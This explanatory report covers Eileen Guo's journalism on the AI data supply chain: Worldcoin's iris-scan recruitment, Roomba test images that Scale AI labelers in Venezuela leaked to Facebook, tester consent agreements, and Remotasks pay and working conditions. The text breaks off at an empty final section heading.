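# Eileen Guo's reporting on data-labeling labor and privacy in the AI supply chain

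## What is data labeling, and how did Eileen Guo come to report on it?

Eileen Guo is an investigative journalist in Los Angeles and a senior reporter at the magazine MIT Technology Review. Since 2022 she has reported on how companies get the personal data they use to train AI systems, and on the people they pay in the process. Her main pieces are an April 2022 investigation, with Adi Renaldi, of the iris-scanning startup Worldcoin; two articles, in December 2022 and January 2023, on photographs that Roomba test vacuums took inside homes; and a July 2025 article on personal documents in a public training data set.

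The vacuum articles concern data labeling, also known as annotation, which means adding human judgments to raw data so that a machine-learning system can learn from it. A computer stores a photograph of a living room as a grid of numbers that give the color of each dot, and nothing in the grid marks where the lamp ends and the ceiling begins. A data labeler draws a box around the lamp and tags it "ceiling_light", then does the same for the sofa and the shoes. During training, the system predicts the labels, and a program compares its predictions with the human answers and slightly adjusts the system's internal numbers to make the next predictions more accurate. After training on enough labeled pictures, the system can usually pick out a lamp in a picture of a new room.

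Guo used the example of dog waste to explain data labeling in an interview for Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023). A robot vacuum recognizes it only because people have already marked it in many other pictures. Those pictures need to look like the places where the robot will work. "The most useful data sets are the most realistic," Guo wrote in *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet* (MIT Technology Review, December 2022), and for a vacuum that means pictures from real homes.

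### What happens to one picture

Suppose a robot vacuum photographs that living room. The picture goes to the manufacturer's servers, where its engineers can open it. The manufacturer then passes it, as a client, to an annotation platform, a company that splits labeling into small tasks and hands them to labelers.

In MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), Karen Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández described what one such platform, Scale AI of San Francisco, does next, drawing partly on the company's training materials. For some jobs, Scale first runs the client's data through its own software, which produces preliminary labels. With or without these labels, the picture then appears on Remotasks, the website where Scale's labelers find work, and a labeler corrects the software's boxes or draws new ones. A second worker typically reviews the result before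 the labels go back to the client, whose engineers train the vision system on them.

So at least two people employed by neither company have seen the living room. Scale's own project and quality staff may have seen it too. Labelers are usually independent contractors who use their own computers. Julian Posada, who was studying data annotators in Latin America for a PhD at the University of Toronto, told Hao and Hernández that in Venezuela parents and children sometimes took turns on a shared machine. The client can have more privacy than the household. On Appen, a rival platform, a labeler's task list shows a title, the number of units, the price per unit and only an anonymized ID for the client.

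Guo calls this route from collection to training the "data supply chain", and told Marketplace that consumers "really have no idea" it exists.

Labeling takes more judgment than just drawing boxes. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan labeler in Colombia, showed Hao and Hernández an Appen task with a satellite image of dense forest, a key that read "tree" and "not trees", and no instructions. The platform had rejected every answer she tried. She had come to believe the client wanted each tree outlined separately, and there were probably thousands. Labelers who get stuck ask one another for help, which Guo told Marketplace is how pictures from test Roombas ended up in Facebook and Discord groups.

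### Scale AI, Remotasks and Outlier

Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI in 2016 as a 19-year-old student at MIT, and the company launched Remotasks the following year. Scale sells labeled data to clients such as carmakers, and Remotasks recruits the people who label it, in countries such as Kenya. Scale said in *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) that it set up a separate platform "to protect customer confidentiality".

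Data labeling became a big business when Volkswagen, BMW and other German manufacturers, afraid of losing their business to Tesla and Uber, began to invest billions in self-driving cars. Florian Alexander Schmidt, a professor at the University of Applied Sciences in Dresden who has studied the industry, told Hao and Hernández that this spending pushed demand for labels to new levels. A self-driving system needs millions of labeled examples, perhaps billions. Labelers produce them by marking the road lines, vehicles, pedestrians, trees and trash cans in every frame of hours of video. For more than a decade, companies that wanted cheap piecework had used Mechanical Turk, a general-purpose site that Amazon opened in 2005, but it could not guarantee a baseline of quality. When the carmakers arrived in 2017, they wanted accuracy of 99% or better, because a few mislabeled frames can kill someone,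 so they turned to specialized platforms that managed their workers more closely.

Scale was one of these. It could deliver accurate labels quickly and cheaply, mainly because it had so many workers. It recruited first in the Philippines and Kenya, where wages were low, outsourcing was an established business and many people spoke excellent English. In 2019 it followed its competitors into Venezuela, where the economy had collapsed and many educated people had internet access but not enough income. The next year it started Remotasks Plus there, a program that promised training and minimum hourly pay.

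By April 2022 Scale was worth $7.3 billion, and its clients included Toyota Research, Lyft and OpenAI. In June 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, invested $14.3 billion in Scale at a valuation above $29 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Wang would leave to work on Meta's AI but stay on Scale's board, and that Meta's stake was reportedly 49%, in nonvoting shares.

Labelers now reach Scale mostly through another website, Outlier, which launched in 2023, according to Laura Martisiute's *Is Outlier AI a Scam?* The evidence for the changeover is informal. The job site AI Gig Jobs describes Remotasks as largely migrated to Outlier, and an anonymous worker, in Glassdoor's *Obnoxious* (2024), recalled joining Remotasks in August 2023 and having to start over after the move. Scale AI now writes of contributors "who work through Outlier". The recruits have also changed. Outlier advertises for mathematicians,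 linguists, writers and legal professionals, and claims more than 900,000 experts in 52 countries. Their tasks include evaluating prompts and computer code for generative AI as well as labeling.

Hamza Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* that in early December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from the staff team that serves AI laboratories, as it reorganized around enterprise and government clients.

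Signing up for Outlier also means handing over data. On October 27, 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, alleging that Scale illegally monitors Outlier's freelancers. According to a Reuters report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), noyb counts up to 19 trackers, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, and objects that workers must submit identity documents and face video to an outside verification firm. Luís Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reports noyb's allegation that advertising trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook also ran while people worked. Scale rejected the allegations the next day. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*,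 reported Scale's reply that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. At the start of November, no regulator had found wrongdoing.

### Guo's beat and the Worldcoin investigation

Before becoming a technology reporter, Guo worked in international development, including two and a half years in Kabul, where she co-founded a company for citizen journalism and civic technology. She then freelanced for about six years. When she joined MIT Technology Review, Talking Biz News reported that she would cover technology policy, ethics and social justice. On her website, Guo describes her freelance beat as "inequality, injustice, and unintended consequences" and her current one as the same subjects plus technology. She reports in Spanish and Mandarin as well as English.

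In her earlier work, Guo gathered her own evidence and worked with reporters who knew the place, as she later did for her AI stories. For a 2019 article on US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, she compiled 3,457 of the agency's press releases into a database and analyzed them. After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, she and an Afghan journalist investigated a government biometric database that the Taliban now controlled, and eight months later she wrote about biometrics again.

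Worldcoin, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, promised everyone on Earth a share of a new cryptocurrency. To stop people from claiming twice, it scanned their irises with a chrome ball called the Orb and converted each scan into a code that it could check against earlier ones. Guo noticed that Indonesia, Sudan and Kenya, three of the five countries Worldcoin first presented as successful tests, were poor by the World Bank's measure, and she put together a team across several countries to find out what the company was doing there.

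Guo and Renaldi (2022) interviewed more than 35 people in Indonesia, Kenya, Sudan, Ghana, Chile and Norway. Some had worked for Worldcoin or on its behalf, some had let it scan them, and some had taken part without completing the process. The reporters also watched a sign-up event in Indonesia, read chat groups and app reviews, interviewed Worldcoin's chief executive, Alex Blania, and sent the company seven pages of findings and questions.

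They found people who had little idea what they were joining. In December 2021 Iyus Ruswandi, a furniture maker in the Indonesian village of Gunungguruh, went to an Islamic elementary school because his mother had heard that a technology company was giving out social assistance there. He asked a representative which charity it was but learned nothing new. Elsewhere the incentives were cash, AirPods and talk of future wealth. In Sudan, a contest to win AirPods brought in about 20,000 sign-ups. The head of the school in Indonesia said that a local official had paid 2,000 rupiah, about 14 US cents, for each successful scan. The cryptocurrency had not launched, and after Worldcoin ended a cash-out option in the fall of 2021, the roughly $20 it had promised each new user was in effect an IOU.

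Orb operators were independent contractors with no guaranteed pay. Worldcoin paid operators in each country a commission in Tether, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, for every person they signed up, and let them hire helpers on whatever terms they chose. Bryan Mtembei, a recent engineering graduate in Nakuru, Kenya, signed up between 150 and 200 people at 50 shillings (about 44 cents) each. He said he was told to bring in more people and make more money. Willis Okach, a student in Nairobi, earned 100 shillings per person and signed up 50 people in two days.

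Richard Nieva and Aman Sethi of BuzzFeed News published a separate investigation on April 5, 2022, one day before Guo and Renaldi's. Citing internal documents and eight current and former operators, they put the normal rate at $3 per sign-up and reported that operators who brought in fewer than 500 people a week for two consecutive weeks had to give up the Orb. Local hiring probably explains much of the gap between $3 and 44 cents, though the two figures come from different chains of people.

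By March 2022 Worldcoin had scanned 450,000 people in 24 countries, and Blania told Guo and Renaldi that the company was keeping the data to train its neural networks, the software that recognizes irises and detects fraud. Worldcoin disclosed this in its consent form, which BuzzFeed News quoted and which listed "training of our neural network for the recognition of human irises" among the purposes. But nobody Guo and Renaldi interviewed had heard from an operator that they were a test user, or that the company would train its fraud detection on images of their face and body. Ángel Rodriguez, a subway guard in Santiago, had ticked a box to accept terms in English, which he does not know. By Worldcoin's own account, the app and the link to the form only became available in late 2021, at least a year into testing.

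Worldcoin said that it fully informed every user, that anyone could withdraw consent and have their data deleted, and that it would delete all the biometric data from the tests once it had trained its algorithms. It also said it was moving away from paying commissions per sign-up. Blania conceded some "friction" and attributed it to the company being young. The company dismissed most of the specific cases, including the AirPods contest, as isolated. Thirty-five interviews cannot show how many of the 450,000 users misunderstood what they were agreeing to, so they don't rule this out. But the explanation is weak, because the commission gave operators in every country the same reason to rush sign-ups.

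Sixteen months later, Worldcoin had still not clarified whether it had deleted the test users' data, as promised, or stopped training on scans, Guo wrote in *Worldcoin just officially launched. Here’s why it’s already being investigated*, an August 2023 MIT Technology Review newsletter. By then, authorities in France, Germany and Britain were making inquiries, and Kenya had suspended the project. Worldcoin has since shortened its name to World. In May 2025, it claimed 26 million sign-ups, 12 million of them with a completed biometric scan, according to Privacy Guides (2025).

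Worldcoin's operators recruited people to supply raw data through scans of their own eyes and faces. This was data collection rather than labeling, in which workers add judgments to pictures of other people's homes or streets. The people scanned had roughly the same role as the Roomba testers in Guo's next investigation.

Some training data is collected without recruiting anyone to supply it. In *A major AI training data set contains millions of examples*, Guo (2025) reported on a study of DataComp CommonPool, a collection of images and captions scraped from the web. Researchers audited 0.1% of the set and found thousands of images of passports, credit cards, birth certificates and other identifying documents. From these they estimated that the whole set probably holds millions. The study, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), reports that the set contains 12.8 billion samples and has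 been downloaded more than two million times.

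## How did photographs from test Roombas reach Facebook, and what had the testers agreed to?

The Roomba pictures came from homes where at least one person had signed an agreement, whereas nobody asked the people whose passports ended up in CommonPool. iRobot, the Massachusetts company that makes the Roomba, lent vacuums to testers and used the recordings to train its software. In her December 2022 article, Guo traced some of those recordings to Facebook. Several testers then contacted her, and in January 2023 she reported what they had signed and how they had understood it.

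### From private homes to Facebook

The pictures came from development robots, versions of the Roomba J7 that iRobot had modified to record and send images for research. iRobot never sold these robots. During 2020 they ran in the homes of iRobot employees and of people the company calls "paid data collectors". iRobot named France, Germany, Spain, the United States and Japan among the countries, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022).

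Images went from iRobot's servers to Scale AI and then to its labelers, some of them in Venezuela. In the fall of 2020, labelers there posted screenshots of their tasks to private groups on Facebook, Discord and other sites. MIT Technology Review obtained 15 of the screenshots in 2022, and iRobot confirmed that its robots had taken the pictures.

Most of the screenshots are mundane. They show rooms, a few with people and one with a dog, and boxes around the furniture with labels such as "tv" and "plant_or_flower". Some of the boxes are high on walls and ceilings, out of a vacuum's reach. iRobot wanted these labels because it had plans beyond obstacle avoidance. MIT Technology Review reported that in 2018 Mario Munich, then iRobot's senior vice president of technology, said the company wanted a robot to know its surroundings so it could adapt its behavior to them. The development robots' cameras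 pointed upward to capture more household objects, according to HotHardware's *It Sucks When Your Robot Vac Records You On The Toilet*, and from floor level that angle also captures people's faces.

Two of the images are much more sensitive. Guo's December 2022 article describes a series of video stills of a young woman sitting on the toilet with her shorts at mid-thigh. Her face is blocked in the main picture but visible in the smaller frames below. The other image shows a boy of about eight or nine lying on his stomach in a hallway and looking at the robot. His face was visible in the original, and the magazine covered it before publishing the picture.

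Guo told Marketplace that the screenshot of the woman came with a note for the labelers that read, "Don't tag this image, it's only here for your context." Workers saw her face even though they didn't need to label the picture, which was presumably there to help them make sense of neighboring frames.

iRobot told MIT Technology Review that it had shared more than 2 million images with Scale, and it had sent an unknown number to other annotation platforms. Fifteen out of 2 million is about 1 in 133,000. This isn't an estimate of how often images leaked, because the 15 are only the ones that reached a reporter, out of private groups that outsiders can't search. It is a minimum. In MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), Guo wrote that her interviews with labelers and with researchers who study them suggested that other images had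 probably got out too.

### Why a contract did not keep the images private

The labelers posted the pictures to get help, and Guo does not think they meant any harm. She told Marketplace that they were puzzled by strange shapes in homes very different from those in Venezuela. Workers had started the Facebook groups themselves and also used them to get advice on handling payments.

iRobot and Scale both said that posting the images broke the agreements between them, and Scale added that the workers had broken their own agreements with it. This doesn't contradict Guo's explanation. A labeler who doesn't know what an object is, and who can find nobody at the company to ask, may well break a confidentiality rule in order to do the job properly.

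Executives in the industry know that this happens. Kevin Guo, chief executive of Hive, a Scale competitor that also uses contractors, told the magazine that companies have to assume distributed workers will ask each other for help. Company policy always forbids it, he said, "but it's very hard to control", and he did not think Hive had the right controls for its workforce. His remarks, which HotHardware quotes at some length, suggest that iRobot would have run much the same risk with another platform.

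The testers' privacy depended on a chain of contracts between the tester and iRobot, iRobot and Scale, and Scale and each labeler. A tester in Germany had no agreement with the worker in Venezuela who was looking at her kitchen, and probably didn't know this worker existed. Scale could drop a worker who broke the rules, but by then other people would have seen the picture. Labelers generally used their own computers, so neither company controlled the screens that displayed the pictures.

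With safeguards this weak, the content of the pictures matters, and iRobot left the faces in. According to Guo, the company saw nothing wrong with letting contractors see them and objected only to the pictures being online. iRobot had some reason to keep people in the training data. It says its retail j series robots automatically delete any image in which they detect a person, and software has to learn to detect people from pictures of people. But a labeler can draw a box around a person whose face is blurred, and doesn't need a person in the picture to label a ceiling light.

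iRobot did have a filter of some kind. AdGuard's *This sucks* summarizes the company's claim that it removes images of people who are naked or otherwise compromised before it hands data over. iRobot did not explain how the woman on the toilet got through.

### How iRobot responded

Shortly after the magazine asked about the images in the fall of 2022, iRobot ended its contract with Scale. Colin Angle, then its chief executive, defended the company in a LinkedIn post titled *Building Smart Robots Requires Responsible Development*. He wrote that an annotation provider had leaked the pictures and that iRobot was investigating and taking measures to prevent a similar leak. Guo told Marketplace that iRobot had not answered any of her questions about what those measures were. Angle also objected to the magazine publishing the images of the child and the woman, which iRobot had asked it to withhold.

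Angle's main point was that none of the pictures came from customers. Guo accepts this, and told Marketplace it was "a little bit of a relief", because she had begun the investigation worried that iRobot was training on customers' data. However, owners of the J7 could already choose to submit images for machine learning, and Angle wrote that iRobot wasn't using these yet but would in the future.

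Accounts of how many people iRobot notified don't quite match. Angle wrote that the company had alerted "the employee and other data collector impacted by the leak", which sounds like two people. Guo told Marketplace that iRobot said it had informed 15 individuals. Angle may have meant only the two sensitive images, or several of the pictures may have come from the same home. iRobot did not respond when Guo asked whether it would notify its other testers, and the testers who contacted her had heard nothing. One of them, an engineer named Greg, compared this with a theft of credit card data at the retailer Target, which he said would tell all its customers, not just one.

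### Who the testers were

Nearly a dozen people who had taken part in iRobot's data collection between 2019 and 2022 came forward after the first article. They had signed nondisclosure agreements, so Guo identified them by first name or initial, or not at all.

Greg had tested more than 50 products over a decade, from sneakers to home cameras, when he unboxed a preproduction Roomba in December 2019. Many testers like him come through Betabound, a website where the California company Centercode recruits volunteers to test its clients' products. MIT Technology Review reviewed all 6,200 tests listed there and found that iRobot had used the site since at least 2017. In December 2022, the month of Guo's first article, iRobot was recruiting in Germany. James Baussmann, an iRobot spokesperson, confirmed that the company had used Betabound but said that not all of its data collectors came from there.

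The phrase "paid data collectors" overstates how well the testers were compensated. According to Betabound's guidance, testers are not paid because payment would make their feedback less honest. They may get gift cards or keep the product. iRobot took its robots back and gave gift cards of $30 to $120 for running the vacuum several times a week over multiple weeks. A tester whom Guo calls B got $30 for three months of daily recordings, or about 33 cents a day. Baussmann said the amount varied with the work involved.

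The phrase also distinguishes testers from customers, a distinction many testers reject. They think of themselves as part of iRobot's community, and at least one liked his test Roomba enough to buy the product later. Centercode encourages this. In a marketing post, it described beta testers as potential "brand ambassadors" for its clients' products.

### What the agreements said

When the magazine first asked about the 15 images, iRobot said it had a consent agreement for each one but declined to show any, citing "legal reasons". About half a dozen testers then independently shared similar versions of a "global test agreement for development robots", which they had signed between 2019 and 2022. The agreement is roughly 1,300 words long and contains most of what iRobot told them about privacy.

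In the agreement, iRobot accepts the role of data controller. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, the controller decides why and how to process personal data, and must collect it for legitimate purposes and keep it secure. iRobot also promises to vet outside vendors "for privacy and data security", bind them to "strict confidentiality" and sign a data processing agreement with them. The tester agrees that iRobot may use text, video, images and audio for a long list of purposes, from market research and trade presentations to "internal training, including machine learning and object detection".

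None of the agreements the magazine saw state that other people will look at the images. A reader who knows how machine learning works could guess this from the phrase "object detection", but the word "internal" suggests the opposite. One tester told Guo he had assumed the video was only for internal checks if something went wrong.

Baussmann did not dispute that the global agreement was genuine. He said that the language covered many kinds of test, including ones in which people just photograph a stuck robot, and that tests meant to produce images for annotation had their own specific terms. He also said that iRobot could not be sure Guo's sources had taken part in the work her first article described. Both points could be right. If the separate terms told testers that contractors abroad would view and label their pictures, much of the complaint about disclosure would no longer hold. iRobot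 could have shown this by releasing the agreements, but it had refused to do so.

Greg believes that iRobot broke its promise about vendors, but the wording of that promise makes this hard to establish. iRobot promised to vet its vendors for data security and bind them to confidentiality. iRobot and Scale both say that confidentiality agreements existed and that the leak violated them. A leak by someone bound to secrecy does not by itself mean that iRobot broke its promise to bind them. The promise to vet vendors is a better basis for Greg's complaint, since Scale's system let workers post clients' pictures in a Facebook group. Guo left the legal question open and reported that the testers felt misled either way.

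US law would give the testers limited help. Justin Brookman, a privacy specialist at Consumer Reports, told Guo for her first article that companies face fairly low legal barriers when they collect data directly from consumers. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against deceptive or unfair practices, but the law defines both narrowly. Privacy cases have mostly rested on deception, and the government has to prove harm to show that a practice is unfair. An agreement that never mentions human viewers is harder to challenge as deceptive than one that says there will be none.

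### What the testers understood

The Mozilla Foundation's privacy reviewers wrote in *iRobot Roombas* that it was unclear whether the testers knew people could watch the videos, and added, "We're guessing not." The testers themselves gave more varied answers.

Some testers had not read the agreement closely. One had skimmed the terms and missed the part about sharing video with third parties, which he said would have given him pause. B had "perused" the agreement and assumed it was boilerplate, and said he "just wanted a free product". He had expected people inside the company to view and tag his pictures, but not that they might end up online. He resented that a company that had sworn its testers to secrecy would "subcontract their most intimate work to the lowest bidder".

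Others who knew the technology still underestimated how much of the work people do. Greg expected some human review, but he thought the software would handle about 80% of the work and people would handle only the exceptions. That belief is mostly wrong for training data, though Guo told Marketplace it is common even among people who understand AI.

Igor, who works in IT for a bank and keeps his sensitive files on his own servers at home, gave the account most favorable to iRobot. He understood that the robot would take video inside his home and that someone would tag it. He thought that iRobot "handled the disclosure of the data collection responsibly", and pointed to the agreement and to the sticker on the robot that warned of video recording. But he added that he was "not an average internet user", and he didn't think consent to the recording justified storage and controls that "allowed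 a contractor to export the data".

His distinction is useful because iRobot repeatedly defended how it collected the data. "Participants are informed and acknowledge how the data will be collected," Angle wrote. Most of the testers Guo quotes knew that a camera was running but objected to what happened to the recordings afterward, which a neon green sticker doesn't explain.

Several Americans were also surprised that their data had left the country. The global agreement warned participants outside the United States that iRobot might process their data in countries with weaker protection than their own. It had no such warning for participants in the United States, though Scale was sending work to Venezuela. Albert Fox Cahn, the executive director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told Guo that Americans don't have legal protections like those Europeans have against their data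 being stored abroad.

These testers came forward after reading an article about a leak, so they can't show how many of iRobot's participants felt misled. The agreements are stronger evidence because their wording doesn't depend on how the signers felt later. Half a dozen people signed similar agreements over three years, and those agreements don't mention the labelers.

### One signature for a whole household

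Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, reviewed the agreements for Guo. Companies know that few people read such documents, but Winters objected that with this one, "even if you do read it, you still don't get clarity".

Only the tester signs the agreement, but the robot also records other residents and visitors, such as the boy in the hallway. Cahn objected that the agreement leaves one person to "unilaterally affirm the consent of every person within the home". Clearer wording would not solve this, because a partner, roommate or guest would still not have signed it.

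iRobot's answer was to ask testers to remove anything sensitive from the space where the robot ran, "including children". For a single cleaning run this may be feasible. Over several weeks, in a family home, it is a lot to ask. Dennis Giese, a PhD candidate at Northeastern University who studies the security of robot vacuums, told Guo that the machines "can drive around in your home—and you have no way to control that". Cahn made the same point about the agreement, which he said did not reflect how the product operates.

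Deirdre Mulligan, a professor in the School of Information at UC Berkeley, argued that iRobot, as a manufacturer acting as data controller, can't "offload all responsibility" for privacy in the home onto an employee or a volunteer. Jessica Vitak, who studies research consent at the University of Maryland, noted that the agreement gives testers much of the responsibility without telling them "how things might go wrong". iRobot could have explained in one sentence that contractors in other countries would view the images on their own computers, which would have let testers decide whether $30 was worth it.

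### What became of iRobot

When the articles appeared, Amazon was trying to buy iRobot for about $1.7 billion, and the Federal Trade Commission was reviewing the deal on competition grounds. Marketplace described that review as unrelated to the leak. The companies later abandoned the deal, and Amazon blamed "undue and disproportionate regulatory hurdles".

iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and proposed to hand control to its main Chinese supplier, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Roomba Maker iRobot Files for Bankruptcy and Will Go Private* (2025). The supplier, Shenzhen Picea Robotics, completed the takeover on January 23, 2026 and now owns the whole company. In its announcement, iRobot (2026) said it had set up a separate US subsidiary, iRobot Safe, with an independent board of US citizens, to protect American consumers' data and keep it apart from the foreign owner. The announcement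 does not mention data from testers.

iRobot still sells vacuums with cameras. The most expensive of the five Roombas it launched in the United States in July 2026 uses cameras to avoid obstacles, according to *iRobot Debuts Five Self-Emptying Roombas, Most Under $1,000* (Davis, 2026).

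## How were Remotasks workers in Venezuela paid and treated?

Karen Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández, not Guo, published the fullest account of pay and conditions on Remotasks in Venezuela. It appeared in MIT Technology Review in April 2022, eight months before the first Roomba article, and academic researchers have since added interviews, surveys and payroll data. This evidence describes the workforce behind the Roomba images. It does not identify the individuals who posted them, but the screenshots went up in the fall of 2020, about halfway through Remotasks Plus, the hourly-pay program that Scale ran in Venezuela from March 2020 to April 2021.

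### Why labeling companies recruited in Venezuela

In the late 2010s Florian Schmidt, the Dresden professor, found a surprising amount of web traffic to labeling sites from Venezuela. Most online piecework went to countries with established outsourcing industries, such as India, and he could not explain the Venezuelan traffic. Julian Posada, now at Yale, told Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, that Schmidt's finding gave him the subject of his PhD.

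The workforce grew out of an economic collapse in a country that had recently been rich. Oil brought in 99% of Venezuela's export earnings, according to *Deeply Embedded Wages* (Posada, 2024). Oil prices fell in 2014, and by 2021 the economy was 80% smaller than in 2013. But the oil years had left the country with many university graduates, free electricity, subsidized internet access and cheap laptops called Canaimas, which the government had given to schoolchildren. Schmidt told Hao and Hernández that it takes "a mixture of poverty and good infrastructure" to produce this kind of workforce.

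Labeling also paid in dollars at a time of rapid inflation. One worker, Katherine, told Posada the dollar could gain about 7% against the bolivar between nine in the morning and one in the afternoon. Another, Enrique, said his wife earned the minimum wage, about $2.30 a month at that day's rate. He estimated that his household of four needed about $50 a week for food.

Compared with these wages, a few cents per picture could seem like good pay. Allan González began labeling street scenes for the platform Spare5 in 2019, for 50 cents to $1 a task. In *Latin America* (Botero Castro, López Molina and Sanabria Restrepo, 2023), he said he could earn in a day what others in Venezuela earned in a month. He also called the job "a bit like slave labor". Each task had a time limit of 5 to 20 minutes, and he got nothing if he ran over.

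By mid-2018, an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with Spare5 and Hive Micro, and they made up 75% of the workforce at each. Scale did not arrive in Venezuela until 2019, though some later articles apply this percentage to it. Registrations only roughly measure how many people worked, because some labelers had several accounts and some families shared one.

When Scale's executives noticed more Venezuelans signing up, they saw a chance to make the country a hub for labeling lidar data, the company's most laborious work. Lidar is a laser scanner that gives a self-driving car a three-dimensional cloud of points, and labelers draw boxes around the objects in it. Scale recruited with referral codes and a social media campaign that, according to Hao and Hernández, led people to believe they could make a lot of money. Later in 2019, Uber bought the company that owned Spare5 and restricted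 access to the platform, and large numbers of Spare5's labelers moved to Remotasks.

Remotasks workers in Venezuela had few other platforms to turn to. Appen soon had almost no work for new accounts. Hive Micro was the easiest to join, but it paid the least and had the most disturbing material, such as terrorist imagery.

### The course of Remotasks Plus

Scale presented Remotasks Plus as a way to help Venezuelans through the crisis. In early 2020 it put up a Remotasks page just for Venezuela and pushed users to join the invitation-only program. Besides the training and minimum hourly pay, Scale offered bonuses and what looked like a chance to advance inside the company. The pandemic began within a month, and membership grew.

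Many members soon noticed that the system was counting fewer hours than they had worked, which lowered their weekly pay. They also faced stricter standards and a greater risk of suspension if they were slow or imprecise. Matt Park, Scale's senior vice president of operations, told Hao and Hernández that Remotasks "invests heavily in training and support", and mentioned a boot camp, live training sessions and a Spanish-speaking team on call around the clock. Workers said this wasn't enough to meet the standards.

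A few months in, Scale stopped paying for any time beyond 60 hours a week. At a rate of 90 cents an hour, for example, someone who worked 75 hours would earn $54 instead of $67.50, or 72 cents for each hour worked. The cap limited pay rather than working hours, so it didn't protect workers from exhaustion the way a limit on hours can.

Scale kept advertising on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, with testimonials and stock footage of stacks of dollars. A university student in the program, who asked to remain anonymous, said "they sell you this like a long-term job".

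Workers mostly had to take complaints to trainers, community managers and recruiters, many of whom were also contractors with no power or incentive to change anything. Ricardo Huggines, a former computer engineer who had joined to support his wife and children, said the program threw him out for being too vocal about shrinking payments and growing workloads. Park replied that Scale takes all complaints seriously, and that workers may lose access for consistently poor performance, fraud or spam.

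A worker called Mario told Posada a similar story, which appears in *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work*. Posada gives the platforms pseudonyms, so Mario's account can't be linked to a particular company. He was in a program that paid by the hour, and one day he found that seven or eight hours of night work had not been counted. He asked the moderators about it at around ten in the morning, and they told him to wait for a solution. By seven that evening they had removed him from the group.

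Remotasks Plus became more disorganized over time. The platform could crash in the middle of a task, and workers were later penalized for not finishing it. On the program's Discord server, which Hao and Hernández could read, people often complained that payments were weeks or even months late. At the start of 2021, Scale slashed the bonuses. In April it closed the program and moved everyone back to ordinary Remotasks. Some workers had heard that this was to punish people who had cheated, but Scale told them on Discord that the program had been an experiment, which was now over.

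Many workers say they never got their last payment. Park said company records showed "no outstanding payments or pay-related support inquiries from this program". But one worker had screenshots of an eight-month dispute with customer service, which an agent marked as resolved even though she still hadn't been paid. Her case suggests that Park's statement and the workers' complaints could both be accurate, since an unpaid claim would no longer count as an outstanding inquiry once an agent closed it.

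### What the payroll data show

Hao and Hernández relied largely on workers who were willing to talk, and people with a grievance have more reason to talk. To get around this problem, Posada, Quijano and Tubaro, in *How do platforms pay data workers*, used a data set from Remotasks that covered every Venezuelan in the program from start to finish, with hours worked, quality scores, bonuses and payments. They compared the data to interviews with former participants.

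Some of their findings support Scale. The program's workforce grew steadily throughout 2020, and many people who had been labeling on the side made it their main source of income. A few contributors did most of the work, while the majority put in limited time.

The study also supports the workers' complaints about the rules. Posada and colleagues found that the criteria for bonuses, sanctions and extra hours were unclear, and they criticize the cap on paid hours for ignoring workers' circumstances. They give worsening conditions as one reason participation fell in 2021.

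The program's growth in 2020 shows that many Venezuelans preferred it to their alternatives, which were very poor that year, but not that Scale kept its promises. The more people came to depend on the program for their main income, the more its closure hurt them.

The data set is less useful for checking the complaint about undercounted hours. If the system failed to record part of a worker's night shift, those hours would also be missing from Scale's data, and only the worker's own notes or screenshots could show the gap.

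### Pay and discipline outside the program

Park told Hao and Hernández that workers in Venezuela earned an average of a little more than 90 cents an hour on Remotasks. The reporters also opened their own account. In two hours, Hernández finished a tutorial and 20 tasks that paid a penny each, and earned 11 cents. This doesn't refute Park's average, because Hernández was a beginner and spent part of that time on training. But it does show that average pay can vary a lot depending on whether it includes the time people spend learning a task.

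Ninety cents an hour was far above the Venezuelan minimum wage, which was under $20 a month in 2021. But at that rate, someone would have to work about 56 hours a week to earn the $50 that Enrique's household needed for food. Posada has reported pay as low as 50 cents an hour during the pandemic, according to Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026).

Some companies have paid more for similar work. DignifAI, a US company based in Colombia, employs mainly Venezuelan migrants and Colombians who used to live in Venezuela. Its head of operations told Botero Castro and colleagues that it paid $2 to $20 an hour, though without social benefits. But such firms have only a tiny share of the market. Milagros Miceli, who studied two of them for her PhD, told Hao and Hernández that one such firm might improve the lives of 50 workers.

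The platforms also controlled the work closely. All three that Posada studied used hidden tests, in which workers labeled a picture that the client had already labeled. If the answers differed, the software could ban the worker from the task or, in more serious cases, close the account. Workers got no explanation, and those expelled from a platform lost any money left in their accounts. Workers also had to pass a qualifying exam before starting a task, and they were not paid for time spent on exams and training.

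Remotasks workers told Hao and Hernández that they sometimes spent hours on tasks and received only a fraction of the listed amount. Others lost work, and the pay for it, during Venezuela's frequent power outages. Park said that the platform saves work automatically and that bugs had "in rare cases" displayed wrong pay estimates. A wrong estimate would explain why a worker received less than the listed amount, but the worker would already have done the task.

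Venezuelans suspected that Scale treated people in richer countries better. Park denied this and said that pay depended on the project, not on geography. Workers in North Africa suspected the same, and some had tried to protest when Scale cut their pay by more than a third within months. According to eight workers and screenshots from the project's Discord, Scale threatened to ban anyone who took part in "revolutions and protests". It also introduced a quota, and the workers estimated that about 20 people lost their place on the project for missing it. Park did not deny the pay cut, but said the new rates brought the project into line with similar ones.

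### Getting the money out

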